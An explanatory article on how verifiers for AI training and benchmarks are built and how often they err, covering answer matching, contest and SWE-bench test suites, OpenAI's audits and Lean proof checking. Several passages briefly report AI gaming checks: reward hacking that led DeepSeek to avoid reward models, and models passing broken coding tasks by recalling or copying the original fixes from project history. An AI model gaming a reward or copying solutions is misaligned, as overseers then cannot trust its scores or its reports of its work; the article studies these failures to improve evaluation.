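# How verifiers for AI training and testing are built, and whether AI can build them

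## What a verifier is and how its errors are counted

A verifier is any program, model or procedure that takes a proposed answer to a task, called a candidate, and returns a verdict, such as pass or fail, or a score. The candidate may be a number, an essay, a computer program, a proof, or the whole sequence of actions by which an AI agent tries to carry out an instruction. Teachers' answer keys and software companies' test suites are verifiers that existed before language models, the AI systems that write text and code. Language models increased the number of verdicts people need. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained one model in 10,400 steps with 512 candidates per step, which required more than five million verdicts.

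Most tasks from real work have no verifier. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on getting AI agents to write verifiers, explains that these tasks stay out of training until someone writes one for them, which is slow and expensive. Whether AI can take over that job depends on how often the verifiers it writes are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### One answer key, three uses

A school mathematics competition might ask for the sum of all the positive divisors of 120. The answer key is 360. A short program can read the number that a model has put in a marked place at the end of its solution and compare it with the key. The program and the key together make a verifier.

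The simplest use is a benchmark, which runs a model on a set of such problems and reports the share of its answers that pass. A mistake in the answer key makes the model's score wrong but doesn't change the model.

When nobody has the answer key, a model can write a hundred solutions to a problem, but something has to pick one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second network to predict the label. For each new problem, that network ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one. How much this helps depends heavily on the verifier. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of mathematics problems. With enough samples, at least one solution was right on 98% of the problems, but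 picking the most common answer got only about 43% of them.

The third use is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model tries tasks repeatedly, and the training procedure makes passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 answers to each question, and the verifier gives each answer a reward, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The procedure subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers correctly reach 360, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make text with a positive value more probable and text with a negative value less probable. Two other terms in the formula keep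 each adjustment small and hold the model close to an earlier version of itself. If all 16 answers pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the verdicts on that question.

The model doesn't need to see worked solutions. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, using answer matching for mathematics and test cases for code, plus a reward for following the required format. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This kind of training also passes the verifier's mistakes on to the model, because it treats a wrong candidate that passes exactly like a right one.

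### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes from such results, claiming that how easily people can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei starts by observing that checking a solution can take far more or far less work than finding one. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

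People can also make checking easier by working in advance. Without an answer key, checking a solution to the divisor problem means more or less solving it again. Once someone has written down the answer, 360, every later check takes almost no work. Test cases do the same for code, since running a program on prepared inputs is much quicker than reading it line by line. This matters for any plan to have AI build verifiers, because these quick checks are possible only after someone has done the harder work of preparing the key or the tests correctly.

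Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** many checks can run at once.
- **Low noise:** the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- **Continuous reward:** the verifier can rank solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The divisor problem has the first four but lacks the fifth, since an answer of 359 fails just as 12 does. Wei notes that most benchmarks lack it too, but that averaging many pass-or-fail results still gives a graded score. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in November 2025, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025). He says the task needs automated rewards and attempts that use few resources, and adds that it must be resettable, so that each new attempt can start from the same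 place.

Despite its name, the law is an empirical generalisation, and Wei's main evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Most benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains very few hard-to-verify tasks and can't show that AI does worse on them. The claim is also harder to refute because Wei predicts that AI will solve every easily verified task that is possible to solve, and a defender could always call an unsolved task impossible.

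A fairer test would use tasks that people can already do. If a task had all five properties and models stayed bad at it through years of heavy training, that would count against the law. So would fast gains from training on tasks with few of the properties. Recent evidence mostly supports Wei's law. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found continued exponential gains on some capabilities in November 2026 but weaker results on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

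Whether a task can be verified may depend partly on who is attempting it. For example, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models on reproducing a published machine-learning experiment and graded each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5 when graded pass-or-fail, although models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a verifier would have found almost no difference between them, and the task would have looked unverifiable. This is a single task, but it suggests caution about treating "hard to verify" as permanent.

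### Two kinds of error

Of Wei's five properties, low noise is the one that people can measure most directly. A verifier can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a wrong candidate that passes. A false rejection is a right candidate that fails. Two rates describe how often each happens:

- The **true positive rate (TPR)** is the share of right candidates that pass. A TPR of 90% means that the verifier falsely rejects 10% of right candidates.
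- The **true negative rate (TNR)** is the share of wrong candidates that fail. A TNR of 95% means that it falsely accepts 5% of wrong candidates.

Anyone who uses the verdicts usually wants a different number, the share of passing candidates that are right. That is the verifier's precision, and it depends on the candidates as well as on the verifier. If *p* is the share of all candidates that are right, then

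precision = (*p* × TPR) / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − TNR)).

Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 95%, and 100 of 1,000 candidates are right. It passes 90 of the right candidates and 5% of the 900 wrong ones, which is 45. So 135 candidates pass, and 67% of them are right. On a harder problem, where only 10 of 1,000 candidates are right, the same verifier passes 9 right candidates and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 15% of those that pass are right.

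| Right candidates among 1,000 | Right ones that pass | Wrong ones that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 49.95 | 2% |

The verifier is the same in every row. As tasks get harder for the model attempting them, right candidates become rarer and a pass becomes less trustworthy. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this, because the verifier gives the correct verdict on about 95% of candidates in both the 100-right and the 10-right case. On hard tasks, precision is low almost entirely because of false acceptances. With 10 right candidates, raising the TPR to 100% lifts precision only from 15% to 17%, while raising the TNR from 95% to 99% lifts it to 48%.

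Making more attempts doesn't solve this problem. Iyengar proves that if a system picks at random among the candidates that pass, its chance of submitting a right answer rises with the number of attempts but never exceeds the verifier's precision. In the 10-in-1,000 case, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one candidate is right, but the chance of submitting a right one is only about 15%.

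### What happens with real verifiers

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derived the same relation for training data and then checked it by hand. The model Qwen3-8B answered mathematics problems up to eight times each, with an answer-matching program as the verifier. Three mathematics PhDs then regraded 100 passing answers from each of three groups of problems. They judged 28% of the sampled passes false where the first two attempts had produced both a pass and a fail, 35% where the first pass came at the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came at the fifth to eighth. Some of the answers they judged false may have had the right number but bad reasoning. The language models that regraded other samples in the experiment were told to fail such answers, and the human graders may have applied a similar standard.

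An older model showed a similar pattern. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), researchers read solutions with correct final answers and looked for faulty reasoning. They estimated that the reasoning was faulty in under 5% of these solutions at the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark and in 30% at the hardest.

Both papers report a "false positive rate", meaning the share of passes that are false, or one minus precision. Iyengar uses the term for the share of wrong candidates that pass, or one minus TNR. In the 10-right case above, the first rate is 85% and the second is 5%, so a reader comparing papers has to check which definition each one uses.

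The worked example also holds the TPR and TNR fixed, but a real verifier's rates vary with the model whose answers it checks. Iyengar measured the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, against a stricter set of tests. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A TNR measured on one model's mistakes may therefore be far too high for a stronger model's. The rates also vary with the difficulty of the problem. *Variation in Verification* (2025) scores language models as verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, on which guessing gets 0.5. On hard mathematics problems the score levels off at around 0.65, even for more capable verifiers.

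Asking a verifier to judge an answer repeatedly helps only when its errors are independent. Iyengar studied eight language models judging answers to 500 mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models, so taking a majority vote of nine judgments instead of using one barely changed the results. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the models' mistakes overlapped less, the same change improved results by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

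False rejections also do harm, most clearly when there is no second attempt. Iyengar tested an agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of real software issues with one try each. Discarding every fix that a model-based verifier scored below 0.5 cut the success rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected good fixes and the agent had no replacements. Moving that threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Benchmarks reject right answers too. *Veritas* cites a review in which developers flagged 61.1% of 1,699 coding tasks for tests that could fail valid solutions.

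### Four families of verifier

Tests and answer keys compare a candidate's output with results fixed in advance. Proof assistants, programs such as Lean and Isabelle, check each step of a proof in a formal language against the rules of logic. Reward models are neural networks that learn from human or model judgments to score answers. DeepSeek used them for helpfulness and safety, where it had no answer key. Rubrics are written lists of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a judge model (a language model instructed to grade) applies to an answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes their use for tasks with no checkable result.

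A test suite that passes 5% of wrong programs has the same 15% precision on the hard problem above as a neural network with the same error rates. DeepSeek did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task's author wanted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and says that RLVR has no reward-model error and fails only when a candidate passes without being right. That failure is false acceptance, the same error as the test suite passing 5% of wrong programs.

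## Answer keys and test suites for mathematics and code

Answer keys and test suites check answers mechanically. Most of their mistakes therefore happen because the people who prepared them wrote too few tests or did not foresee a correct answer that looked different from their own.

### Matching an answer against a key

A program that checks mathematics answers must first extract the final answer from its marked place in the solution. If the model omits the marker, the program may find no answer and mark the solution wrong, even if the mathematics is correct.

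The program then has to decide whether the extracted text means the same as the key. Comparing characters would reject 0.5 when the key has 1/2, so verifiers apply rules first. They strip out spaces, convert fractions and decimals to a common form, and use algebra software to test whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero. People write these rules by hand and can't foresee every form an answer might take. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that a rule-based program may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, which is the same angle, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) traces most false rejections to ordinary words in the model's answer or in the key.

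To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets and collected two solutions to each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled whether each answer agreed with the key, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 1,000. They ran three popular matching programs on the answers from one strong model. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the average TPR, which they call recall, was only 86%. It fell to 78% on one of the harder sets and was below 60% on general science questions.

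The 99% figure isn't directly comparable with the hand check by Rao and colleagues, whose graders judged between 28% and 49% of passing answers false. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as right if it agreed with the key, so their figure covers only the matching step and leaves out wrong keys and right numbers that came from bad reasoning.

False rejections become more of a problem as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers accept a smaller share of right answers from stronger models, because those models solve complex problems whose answers the rules can't handle. Even if that share stayed the same, false rejections would make up more of the recorded failures as a model made fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 problems right, and the verifier passes 86% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The verifier rejects 126 right answers along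 with 100 wrong ones, so more than half of the recorded failures are its mistakes. Passes are harder to trust on hard tasks, where the model gets so few answers right that wrongly accepted ones can make up a large share of the passes.

One remedy is to check rejected answers again. Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected, which raised the true positive rate by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98%. Another remedy is to rewrite the question so that its answer has only one natural form.

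### When the key is wrong

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took the second route in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. The answers to such problems are often formulas, which people write in different forms and with different symbols. The team put numbers into the questions so that they would not need a language model to judge whether two formulas agreed, which would have added errors of its own. One problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into photons inside a solid. The final version adds a refractive index of 1.5 and several other values, then asks for the rate at two axion masses, in a stated unit and order. The answer is a pair of numbers that is hard to guess.

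Even so, the team found after the final runs that two questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and it had to accept every convention the AI agents had chosen. A third question was hard to convert to numbers.

The answer key also contained mistakes. The team first concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50 when it could search the web.

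Two incorrect answer keys would have outnumbered the model's one real failure. The team caught the errors because it could go back to the experts, and because a strong model's answers differed from the keys, which showed where to look. With thousands of problems, few people would recheck the key each time a model failed.

### Test suites from programming contests

Two correct programs for the same task may have almost no lines in common, so a verifier for code runs the program and checks what it does. Programming contests, which began in the 1970s, now do this automatically. Competitors read a problem description with a few example inputs and outputs, then submit a program to a server. The server runs it on hidden tests, with limits on time and memory, and reports whether it passed them all.

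A problem reproduced by Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, shows why the hidden tests matter. The program receives two strings of letters. Someone types the first string one letter at a time, but may press Backspace instead of typing any letter. The program must say whether they can end up with the second string. The description gives four examples:

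| String to type | Target | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | yes |
| ababa | bb | no |
| aaa | aaaa | no |
| aababa | ababa | yes |

A program that only checks whether the first string ends with the second gets all four right, but it is wrong in general. For example, typing "abaab" can produce "ba" if Backspace replaces the first and last letters. The first Backspace deletes nothing, and the last one shortens "baa" to "ba". The correct answer is therefore yes, but the program outputs no because "abaab" ends in "ab".

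When language models began to write code, researchers built benchmarks on the same principle. Two of the best known, both from 2021, are HumanEval, which has 164 handwritten problems with short solutions, and APPS, which has 10,000 problems ranging from simple exercises to hard algorithms. While building AlphaCode, a system to compete in programming contests, Li and colleagues made a third set, CodeContests, largely from problems on the contest site Codeforces. Codeforces doesn't display long tests in full, so a copy of its public pages lacks many of the tests the contests used.

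To find out how often these suites passed wrong programs, Li and colleagues picked 50 problems from each that a small version of their model had apparently solved. They checked one passing program per problem by hand.

| Test suite | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, as collected | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
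| CodeContests, with added tests and filtering | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These rates are shares of passing programs, so they depend on how hard the problems were for the model as well as on the tests. They are also rough, because each sample had only 50 programs. The 4% is two programs, and the true rate could be as high as 14%. Still, the fall from 62% to 4% is far too large to be due to chance.

Software made the added tests by slightly changing existing inputs, for instance by raising a number by one or swapping two letters. It then ran 30 programs already known to be correct on each new input, and kept the test only if all 30 gave the same output. Swapping the last two letters of "ababa" in the first example above produces the "abaab" test that catches the faulty program. The software stopped once it had 200 new tests for a problem or had used 10 hours of processor time. From the problems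 set aside for evaluation, Li and colleagues also dropped any with fewer than five hidden or added tests. They dropped any whose tests all had the same correct output too, since a program could pass those by always printing that output.

This was possible because the 30 correct programs supplied the right output for each new input, and any disagreement among them showed that the input broke the problem's rules. A person or model writing tests for a new problem has no such collection of correct programs.

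The last column of the table shows that nearly half of the passing programs were still wrong or too slow. Almost all of these gave correct answers but would have exceeded the contest's time limit. The procedure missed them because a small change to a short input gives another short input, which even a slow program can handle in time.

### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a task

A contest problem comes with a complete description, and the solver starts from an empty file. Most professional programming means changing a large existing program. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built verifiers for that kind of work from records that programmers had already created.

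The records are on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its code and the history of changes. Users open issues to report bugs or ask for features. A programmer submits a fix as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they approve. A careful programmer includes tests with the fix.

Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark in three steps:

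1. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python.
2. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files.
3. They took the code as it stood before each pull request, added only the new tests, and ran them. Then they applied the rest of the pull request and ran the tests again. They kept the task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it, and if everything installed and ran without errors.

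This left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue's text and the old code, but not the tests. Grading software applies the model's change, called a patch, and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. It also runs regression tests, which passed both before and after the original fix, to check whether the patch broke something else. A patch must pass every test in both groups. When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

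Nobody has to write tests for this method, so people can apply it to other repositories at low cost, and later projects have automated even more of it. But it checks each verifier on only two candidates: the old code, which must fail, and the human fix, which must pass. The three steps don't show how the tests would treat a different correct fix or a subtly wrong one. Six in ten tasks have only one test that goes from failing to passing.

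OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large attempt to find the bad problems in SWE-bench. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the problems. Three developers rated each one from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. The developers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, the figure that *Veritas* cites. OpenAI removed any problem that received a 2 or a 3 from any of the three, which eliminated 68.3% in all. It released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

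One problem from the original set came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue described a setting called "copy" that had no effect. The test required the program to show a warning that the setting was out of date, in exact words that nobody could have worked out from the issue because the maintainers had settled on them while discussing the pull request.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. An easier mix of problems could explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

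Reviewers looked mainly for false rejections. They had no rating scale for tests that would accept a wrong fix, only a space for noting other major problems.

### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in model announcements. Progress then slowed, and the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) investigates whether the remaining failures came from limits of the models or flaws in the problems. The company took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

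They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- **Too narrow (35.5%):** the tests insist on one particular way of writing the solution, and so reject others that work.
- **Too wide (18.8%):** the tests check for behaviour that the description never mentions.
- **Other (5.1%):** flaws that fit neither group.

The example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of code, and the issue was a request for those diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new helper function and happened to name it "get_annotation". The test file begins by importing a function with that name, though the name does not appear in the issue. A model can make the diagrams show type hints correctly, but if its helper function has any other name,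 the import fails and the test file stops before checking any diagrams.

A problem from sympy, an algebra library, has the opposite flaw. The original pull request fixed three issues with one function, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its model had trouble with. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, three points above the best score at the time.

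OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks of this kind that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests needed a setting called "edit_only", which the issue didn't require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. SWE-bench uses public code, which models train on. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. A narrow test therefore rewards a model for having seen the answer, because the model can remember a name that the description leaves out. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

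Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent this kind of failure when they built *SWE-Bench Pro*. Its 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, also come from the history of real projects, and the reference solutions average 107 lines of code, compared with 33 in the original SWE-bench. People rewrote each description and added a list of requirements based on the tests. The description was supposed to give any function or class names the tests expected, which would have solved the pylint problem. Reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

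The best score on the public tasks went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI published an audit of it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then went through those 286:

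- **Agents:** AI agents inspected each project's code, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
- **Engineers:** five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

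The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The problems again included strict tests, missing requirements, and descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, where the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

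The fourth category was tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The two reviews differed most on this category. The engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4% of all the public tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Both figures could be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

The top score also shows that models were passing broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory could explain others. Models could also have copied solutions. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June after finding that some models had copied the solution from the project's own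 history.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Without those verdicts, other developers can't check OpenAI's judgments or recalculate their own scores on the sound tasks.

### Why a test for one change defines a task badly

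Serious flaws remained in these benchmarks after two rounds of expert review, and OpenAI attributes this to where the tests came from. A programmer who adds tests to a pull request has already written the fix and wants to confirm that it works. The tests can use names the programmer has just invented, cover everything else in the pull request, and skip mistakes that this fix doesn't make. This does little harm to maintainers, because they also read the code and may have spent weeks discussing it. In a benchmark, nobody reads the code, so the same tests have to separate every acceptable solution from every unacceptable one on their own.

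Contest tests rarely depend on a function's name, because they are written for thousands of strangers and the programs only have to read and print text. Their main weakness was missing cases, which Li and colleagues could largely fix by adding more tests. That wouldn't fix the pylint task, where a correct solution fails because of a name.

Tests from pull requests also let bad work through. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They also approved only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had merged, and the estimate is adjusted for this strictness.

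Half is too high an estimate of false acceptance, though. Many of the refusals were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, which the task never asked the model to follow. Others were for patches that didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and those count fully as false acceptances. The models also couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would, and the newest dated from 2025.

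METR found few cases where the tests rejected a valid patch. The maintainers reviewed some of the failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's first audit. The flaws OpenAI found affect at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified, and a sample of 27 issues is too small to rule out a 16% rate.

In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) measured how much the hidden names matter, using a program built to look for names, file paths and exact messages that a test depends on but the description omits. On a benchmark called SWE-Milestone, 25 of 98 tasks had a test that needed a name or path a solver couldn't have inferred. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one. To check that the names were the cause, Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution,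 and in 126 of 128 cases the tests no longer compiled.

Removing the affected tests left the ranking of models largely unchanged, so flawed tests may still show which model is better even when they measure how good each one is inaccurately. Ding then looked at four more benchmarks. At least a third of the tasks had the flaw where the description was a set of release notes or a summary by a language model, but almost none did where people had screened the tasks for the flaw or had written them to go with their tests.

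## Proof assistants and the formal statements they check

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a test suite checks only the inputs that someone chose. A proof assistant can check such a proof mechanically, and it very rarely accepts a faulty one. The main risk therefore lies in the formal statement, which sets out in a computer language what the proof must establish. A person or a model has to write that statement, and the proof assistant can't check whether it matches what they meant.

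### How a proof assistant works

Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs in an unambiguous formal language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true." In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair that contains a proof of P and a proof of Q, so a proof of the whole statement is a short function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. This function is a proof term, a piece of data that encodes the complete argument.

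Long proof terms are hard to write by hand, so people usually use tactics. A tactic is a small program that carries out one step, such as simplifying an equation, and builds the matching part of the proof term. Users can mark a gap in a proof with "sorry" and fill it in later.

Lean's kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, checks the finished proof term against the rules of logic. If the tactics that build the term contain mistakes, or an AI model makes mistakes in choosing them, the kernel should reject any faulty term that results. This makes Lean well suited to checking the work of an untrusted model.

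Users also need a library of definitions and proved theorems. A theorem about prime numbers needs a definition of "prime", and its proof will rely on simpler theorems. Without a library, every user would have to build all of this from the axioms.

### Thirteen years of work by hand

Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). By 2015 it had a small community of users, but for several years only de Moura and a student, Sebastian Ullrich, added code to it. In 2017 users began a separate mathematical library, mathlib, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl of Carnegie Mellon University led at first. Volunteers did most of the early work, and large donations came later. In 2023 de Moura and Ullrich set up a nonprofit to develop Lean.

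The first two rows below come from the Lean community's *2021*, a review of that year. The last row comes from the community's *Mathlib statistics*, a later, undated count.

| Date | Definitions | Theorems | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 15,437 | 44,038 | 132 |
| End of 2021 | 24,861 | 72,847 | 209 |
| Later count (undated) | 107,386 | 220,675 | 588 |

Mathlib had 2.5 million lines of code by October 2026, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it covers most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and a good part of graduate study.

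The best-known early AI result in Lean depended on mathlib. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues describe, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with help from a second system, AlphaGeometry 2. Before AlphaProof began to practise on its own, it trained on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in mathlib, each pairing an unfinished proof with the tactic that a person had used next. It also needed mathlib's definitions to work on a problem at all. Mathlib had too little Olympiad-style geometry, so DeepMind gave the geometry problem to AlphaGeometry 2.

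### How far to trust the kernel

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the kernel itself has a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, is false. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel was missing a check, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Another user, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced it to a short proof of "False", which no sound system can prove. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

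People who don't want to rely on one kernel can recheck a proof with another that someone else wrote. Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, the main independent checker, because the copy used was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura had some evidence to the contrary. OpenAI had helped to search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and the search found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught.

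Lean now comes with four extra kernels. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts how people used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

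A kernel can accept an invalid proof, but this is rare, and it is unlikely to happen to someone who checks the proof with several up-to-date kernels. Kernels cannot detect a mistake in the formal statement itself.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, with a proof that it works. They write a requirement that, for every input, the output must be a list in which no number is smaller than the one before it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The proof is short and valid, so the kernel accepts it.

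Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, because the program can return a list of zeros. The statement also has to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing equally often in both.

| Requirement | An output it allows for the input [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order and the same length | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order and a rearrangement of the input | only [1, 3, 3] |

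With the last requirement, every input has exactly one acceptable output, and a proof really does show that the program sorts.

A formal statement can also be stronger than the theorem it is meant to express. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. It still compiles, which shows only that the statement is well formed.

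Nobody can prove the false version of Fermat, so anyone who tries will eventually suspect the statement. The first sorting requirement is too weak, which is more dangerous, because a proof is easy to find and nobody then has a reason to recheck the statement. A statement used as a verifier causes false rejections if it is too strong and false acceptances if it is too weak.

### How much a person has to read

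How much a person must read to understand a formal statement doesn't depend on the length of its proof. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last entry left on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalize. The proof is 13 million lines long, but a reader who trusts the kernel can skip nearly all of them, because the statement is about as short as the faulty one above and uses ideas that mathlib already defines.

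The statements of other theorems take far more reading to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and many of the groups aren't in mathlib yet. Xena reports that its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable evidence, since many mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false. But it doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, as in the sorting example.

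### Autoformalization

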